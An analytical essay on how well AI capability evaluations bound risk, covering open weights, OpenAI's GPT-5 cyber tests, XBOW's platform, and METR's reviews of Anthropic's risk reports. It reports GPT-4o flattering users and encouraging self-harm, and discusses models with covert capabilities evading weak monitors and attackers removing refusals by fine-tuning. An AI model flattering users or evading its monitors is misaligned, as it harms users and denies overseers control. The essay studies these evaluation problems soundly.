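A tenfold margin would last 40 months if d is 12, but only 13 months if d is 4. To estimate d, evaluators would have to keep running old models with new setups, which few have a commercial reason to do. The formula also assumes steady progress, so it would not have allowed for a sudden jump like Naptime's.

### Released weights

Retesting and expiry dates depend on the developer being able to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. Copies of such a model remain in use even after a safety claim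 about it expires.

The claim therefore has to cover every setup that people will invent for as long as anyone uses the weights, and no red team can represent them all. Evaluators also lose their advantage in training, because attackers can fine-tune the model too. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight and a more comprehensive set of risk models, but they don't explain how a developer would get that foresight.

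OpenAI nevertheless made an argument of this kind before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attacker unusually clearly, as someone who has technical expertise, can collect training data, and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Playing this attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, then trained it further on biology and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This contributed to the decision to release the weights.

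The bound is only as reliable as the judgement about o3, which came from tests with early-2025 setups. If those tests under-elicited o3, a score below o3's was less reassuring than it seemed. The researchers also tried new scaffolds only briefly on the hacking tasks, although scaffolds are among the things most likely to improve after a release.

OpenAI also argued that attackers could already download models nearly as capable. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before the extra training. Such a comparison should stay valid longer than an absolute bound. People may keep finding better ways to use an old model, but it adds less to the danger as stronger ones become available. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest release, many small increases in capability can add up to a large one.

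Developers can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest starting with limited access, so that developers discover unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. This brings many more people into the search before the irreversible step of releasing the weights, although they can't try everything they could try with the weights.

### Can evaluations give upper bounds?

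Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed search can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, at least while evaluators judge capabilities only from observed behaviour. In *Declare and Justify*, they propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. These assumptions include that the evaluations cover the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid and that the elicitation is adequate. If the reviewers aren't convinced, developers of high-risk systems should stop development. They can still report their test results, but shouldn't use them to argue that the system is safe.

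The defence is that most decisions don't need a bound on everything a model could ever do. A company deciding whether to offer a model through a monitored service may only need to know that amateurs can't use it to attack infrastructure this year. Security laboratories already certify products this way, rating them against attackers up to a stated attack potential. For such a bound, evaluators have to search better than the stated attacker, but they don't have to find the best possible setup.

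Barnett and Thiergart's concession about misuse allows for such a bound in principle, but only while the weights stay secure. They note that experts think determined states could steal the weights of leading models. A bound for amateurs who use a monitored service doesn't cover a state that has stolen the model.

The remaining dispute is mainly over what a developer should do when the premises are plausible but unproven. Goemans and colleagues think that even an imperfect safety case makes developers reason more rigorously and shows where people disagree. Barnett and Thiergart fear that it creates a false sense of security, and want developers to continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability. By Barrett and colleagues' calculations, that standard would exclude nearly every inability argument except those for obviously weak models.

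A standard that depends on whether the decision can be reversed would be easier to defend. Ninety per cent confidence might be enough for a hosted model that the developer retests every few months and can withdraw within a day, if the harm in the meantime would be limited. The same confidence would be a poor basis for publishing weights that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

Developers of the strongest models can no longer make this version of the argument. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 attempts, so its developer can't plausibly claim that it lacks an apprentice's hacking skills. *Safety Cases* predicted in 2024 that inability arguments would not last as models became more useful. Developers of such models have to argue instead that their safeguards will prevent misuse, which *Safety Cases* calls a control argument. That argument also includes a claim of inability,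 that attackers can't get past the safeguards, and much of the evidence for it will again come from red teams that tried and failed.

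## Two developers' assessments checked by outsiders

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and concluded that it fell below the company's threshold for high cyber risk. A year later, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because they lacked certain abilities. Outsiders examined both conclusions. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, ran GPT-5 on its own platform, and METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning.

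### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two kinds of cyber test. The first used more than 100 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at high-school, university and professional level. The model had a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a scaffold that ran its commands. It made 16 attempts at each challenge, from which OpenAI calculated pass@12. This is a generous measure because, by the standard formula, one success in 16 attempts gives a pass@12 of 75%, and two give 95%.

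Even so, the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did no better than OpenAI's earlier systems. Its predecessor, o3, had the best score on the professional challenges, and ChatGPT agent had the best score on the university ones.

The second test used five cyber ranges, four of light difficulty and one of medium. OpenAI ran 30 attempts at each. When gpt-5-thinking had only the goal and a login key, it completed none of the ranges. With a rough plan as a hint, it occasionally completed two of the light ones.

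A model that fails all 30 attempts at a range may still be able to solve it. The failures put its success rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, but a model with a rate just under that would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. In an earlier test, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one light range, then succeeded once when OpenAI ran 30.

The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking. It completed one light range twice without hints, and with hints it was the first model to complete the medium one. OpenAI thought the likely reason was that gpt-5-thinking typically produced shorter solutions. If so, gpt-5-thinking may have stopped too early, a problem that would need to be fixed before drawing conclusions under METR's guidelines. OpenAI doesn't report trying to make the model work for longer.

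Pattern Labs, an outside company since renamed Irregular, tested GPT-5 on the company's own challenges, allowing 50 turns for each. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs found it better than o3, whereas OpenAI's own tests had shown no clear difference. Pattern Labs nevertheless concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, because it had failed the hard challenges. But four tasks are a small sample. If they were randomly selected from hard tasks, a model that could solve half of all such tasks would still fail all four about 6% of the time.

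OpenAI warned that its CTF results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better elicitation could raise them substantially. It then compared these lower bounds with its risk threshold and decided that GPT-5 fell below the threshold. That conclusion depends on the assumption that GPT-5 would also stay below the threshold in untested setups, which the system card doesn't state.

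For biology, OpenAI acted on the possibility that GPT-5 was over the threshold, whereas it had accepted low scores as enough for hacking. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as highly capable and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

### What XBOW's doubling compares

Eight days after the release, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 had made XBOW's agent far more effective. Both work for XBOW and credit its platform with drawing out abilities that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company had a commercial interest in the result.

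The platform gives the model specialised tools that are easier for it to use than those made for people. Several agents each specialise in a class of vulnerability, and a coordinator decides what they should examine next. XBOW had previously run the platform on a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, which it then replaced with GPT-5.

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
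|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other version's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to build an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives for one class of flaw (reading files) | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also ran both versions on the live systems of companies that invite vulnerability reports, and GPT-5 broke into nearly twice as many in the same time.

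The doubling therefore comes from comparing two sets of models on one platform. Estimating the elicitation gap would instead require comparing GPT-5 on XBOW's platform with GPT-5 in OpenAI's scaffold. The doubling also isn't a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, the model in OpenAI's comparison. De Moor and Ziegler mention that o3 had not worked well on their platform, but they give no figures.

The size of the gain also depends on the measure. On the internal benchmark, the score rose by a factor of 1.4, but the share of failed tasks fell by more than half. The gain may be larger in the second row of the table. If both percentages describe the same two runs, the vulnerabilities that both versions found make up 70% of the old version's total and 23% of GPT-5's, so GPT-5 found about three times as many as the old version (0.70 / 0.23). De Moor and Ziegler don't make clear whether they calculated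 the percentages this way.

Outsiders can use the system card to check what the article reports about OpenAI's tests, but they can't rerun XBOW's private benchmark or its attacks on live systems. The live systems may also have changed in the week between the two runs. For one class of web vulnerability, XBOW's automatic checker sometimes accepted invalid exploits from GPT-5, so a few of the successes may have been false if nobody caught them.

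### Does this overturn OpenAI's bound?

XBOW's results don't contradict OpenAI's scores, because XBOW tested GPT-5 with a specialised platform and on different tasks. De Moor and Ziegler explicitly say they are not disputing OpenAI's assessment. Much of the credit for XBOW's results belongs to the platform and the people who built it, rather than to GPT-5 alone.

But an upper bound has to cover the platform too if the threat actor could have a similar one. An amateur in 2025 probably couldn't have built XBOW's system, but a well-funded criminal group or a state could have hired people to build something like it. OpenAI's low scores may therefore have been a poor guide to what such a group or state could do, even if they were a fair guide for amateurs.

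XBOW's findings are most clearly in tension with Pattern Labs' conclusion that GPT-5 did not enable anyone to find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". XBOW's agent was finding and exploiting flaws in companies' live systems, though some may have been too minor to count as operationally relevant. The agent had already been finding flaws in live systems with earlier models, so the objection applies to those models too. It is an objection to judging models without a platform like XBOW's.

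XBOW's results also cast doubt on OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was about as good as o3. If o3 did poorly on the platform and GPT-5 did very well, the two models were not equally capable when given good tools. OpenAI's scaffold may have hidden the difference, as weak scaffolds did in Tang and colleagues' later comparison. By November 2025, GPT-5 had also finished ahead of 93% of human competitors in one of the year's hardest CTF contests, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that it brought no improvement on professional challenges.

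A fair test would run GPT-5 and o3 on the same tasks with equal budgets, once in OpenAI's scaffold and once on XBOW's platform. It would need only four sets of results to separate the model's effect from the platform's, but neither company has published such a test.

### Anthropic's claim that its models lack covert abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers several ways the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Anthropic rated this risk as low. It had previously rated it as very low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security site ai.rud.is.

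The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. Most of the other claims concern the models' aims and the measures that would limit any damage. They matter less if the first claim is true, because even a misaligned model would probably fail to do such harm.

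This inability claim involves no human attacker, so Anthropic can't support it by comparing its testers with one. Anthropic lists several limitations of its argument, including that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

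An assessment is weak evidence of low risk if it would look much the same when the risk was high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is initially 80% sure the risk is low, and that Anthropic would report a low risk 95% of the time if that were true. If Anthropic's methods would miss a high risk 10% of the time, a report of low risk should raise the reader's confidence to 97%. If they would miss it 60% of the time, confidence should rise only to 86%.

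The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. This affects the capability claim too, because a model without the skill to evade a good monitor might still have enough to evade the one Anthropic had.

METR's agreement rests on a check of Anthropic's reasoning, without a second measurement of what the models can do. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the changes it prompted were small. No outside team searched for setups in which the models would do better.

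### When the tests are too easy

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The models had become too good at the tests of autonomous work for the results to distinguish a safe level of ability from a dangerous one, so Anthropic's claim that the models were below the dangerous level rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

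A survey has some value here because the staff use the model every day on real work, with the company's best tools, and may have tried more setups than a formal test would. But the 16 colleagues share an employer and much of the same experience, and they can only report on the ways of using the model they have tried.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had also reached their ceiling by August, and it still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of its report was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97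 from one of the indicators in the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but METR thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the estimate is so close to 2, "below 2" summarizes the evidence poorly, even if it turns out to be correct.

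Measuring whether Anthropic's own researchers are working faster avoids part of the elicitation problem. The relevant setups are the ones the company actually uses, so evaluators don't need to guess what an unknown attacker would try. The measurement is still very uncertain, even though METR had unusually good access between August and October, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Brinsa, METR's main estimate was that capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

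METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so this assessment didn't involve any new elicitation either. Readers also can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### What developers promise about elicitation

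Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which developers set out how they will judge and manage such risks. They could commit a company to a minimum amount of elicitation before it declares a model safe, as the EU's Code of Practice does for its signatories. But they generally commit companies to little that an outsider could check.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

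The best practices fell furthest short in risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how companies decide what risk is acceptable and turn that into measurable thresholds. A company that combined them all would have scored only 39%. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without that definition, it's hard to say how thorough elicitation has to be, because nobody knows how large an error is acceptable.

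Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to leave important decisions to their own discretion. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. A company could clearly break a promise to make 50 attempts per task with a stated token budget, but probably not a promise of appropriate elicitation.

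The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. OpenAI's system card, for example, gives the exact number of attempts at each CTF challenge. The scores also predate the third version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes that version's basic design principle as flexibility, with Anthropic relying on a strong argument that the risk is acceptable.

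Such flexibility can be useful for elicitation, because a fixed list of methods would soon go out of date. But it also makes the result depend on who judges the argument and what happens if they reject it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

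OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed different parts of their reasoning to criticism. With GPT-5, OpenAI published test results and compared them with a threshold, but outsiders could not see an argument that the elicitation had been good enough. Anthropic published a long argument and had METR review it. The review found weak premises, but much of the evidence remained private.

### How Irregular described its test of GPT-5.6 Sol

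Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is a more recent example of evaluators describing their setup. Working with OpenAI in 2026, Irregular tested the model without the cyber safeguards OpenAI uses in deployment, and it warned readers not to treat the results as a direct assessment of how dangerous the model would be with those safeguards. The distinction is important for this model because it refused most attempts in Kassianik and colleagues' tests before OpenAI verified their account.

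| Test suite | Tasks solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: real products with no planted flaws | 19 of 197 | – |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks with many stages | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| Atomic Challenges, medium and hard: network attacks | All | 98% |
| Atomic Challenges, medium and hard: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | All | 91% |
| Atomic Challenges, medium and hard: evading detection | All | 56% |

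The Atomic Challenges cover the same three areas in which Pattern Labs tested GPT-5 a year earlier. GPT-5 averaged 49% on network attacks, 35% on vulnerabilities and 51% on evasion, with easy challenges included. These figures can't measure progress exactly because the tasks and limits may have changed. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges at least once, so this suite can no longer support a claim that the model can't do such tasks.

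FrontierCyber is much harder, but its low score is difficult to use as a bound. Because nobody planted the flaws, nobody knows how many of the 197 tasks have a solution. Some of the 178 failures may reflect the model's limits, while others may be on tasks that no attacker could have completed. The 19 successes are easier to interpret because in each one the model broke into a current product with its normal defences. Some involved previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database system and in several mobile phones.

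For FrontierCyber, Irregular reports the success rate of whichever scaffold performed best. This is closer to what a capable attacker would do than using one scaffold throughout, though picking the highest of several noisy scores may slightly overstate the rate. Irregular doesn't give the number of attempts or the token budget, and both could change the results considerably. Repetition mattered on CyScenarioBench, where the model succeeded in 28% of attempts but solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once.

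The four published descriptions overlap less than one might expect.

| Test | Attempts per task | Limit on each attempt | Scaffold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 on CTFs | 16 | Not stated | One, with standard hacking tools | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 on cyber ranges | 30 | Not stated | One, with standard hacking tools | Not stated |
| Pattern Labs, GPT-5 | "Multiple" | 50 turns | Chosen to maximise performance, no details | Not stated |
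| Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | Best of several on FrontierCyber | Off |

None of these descriptions includes a token budget. AISI's experiments had shown by March 2026 that success on cyber tasks could keep rising up to 50 million tokens, so a reader can't tell whether more tokens would have improved the model's results.
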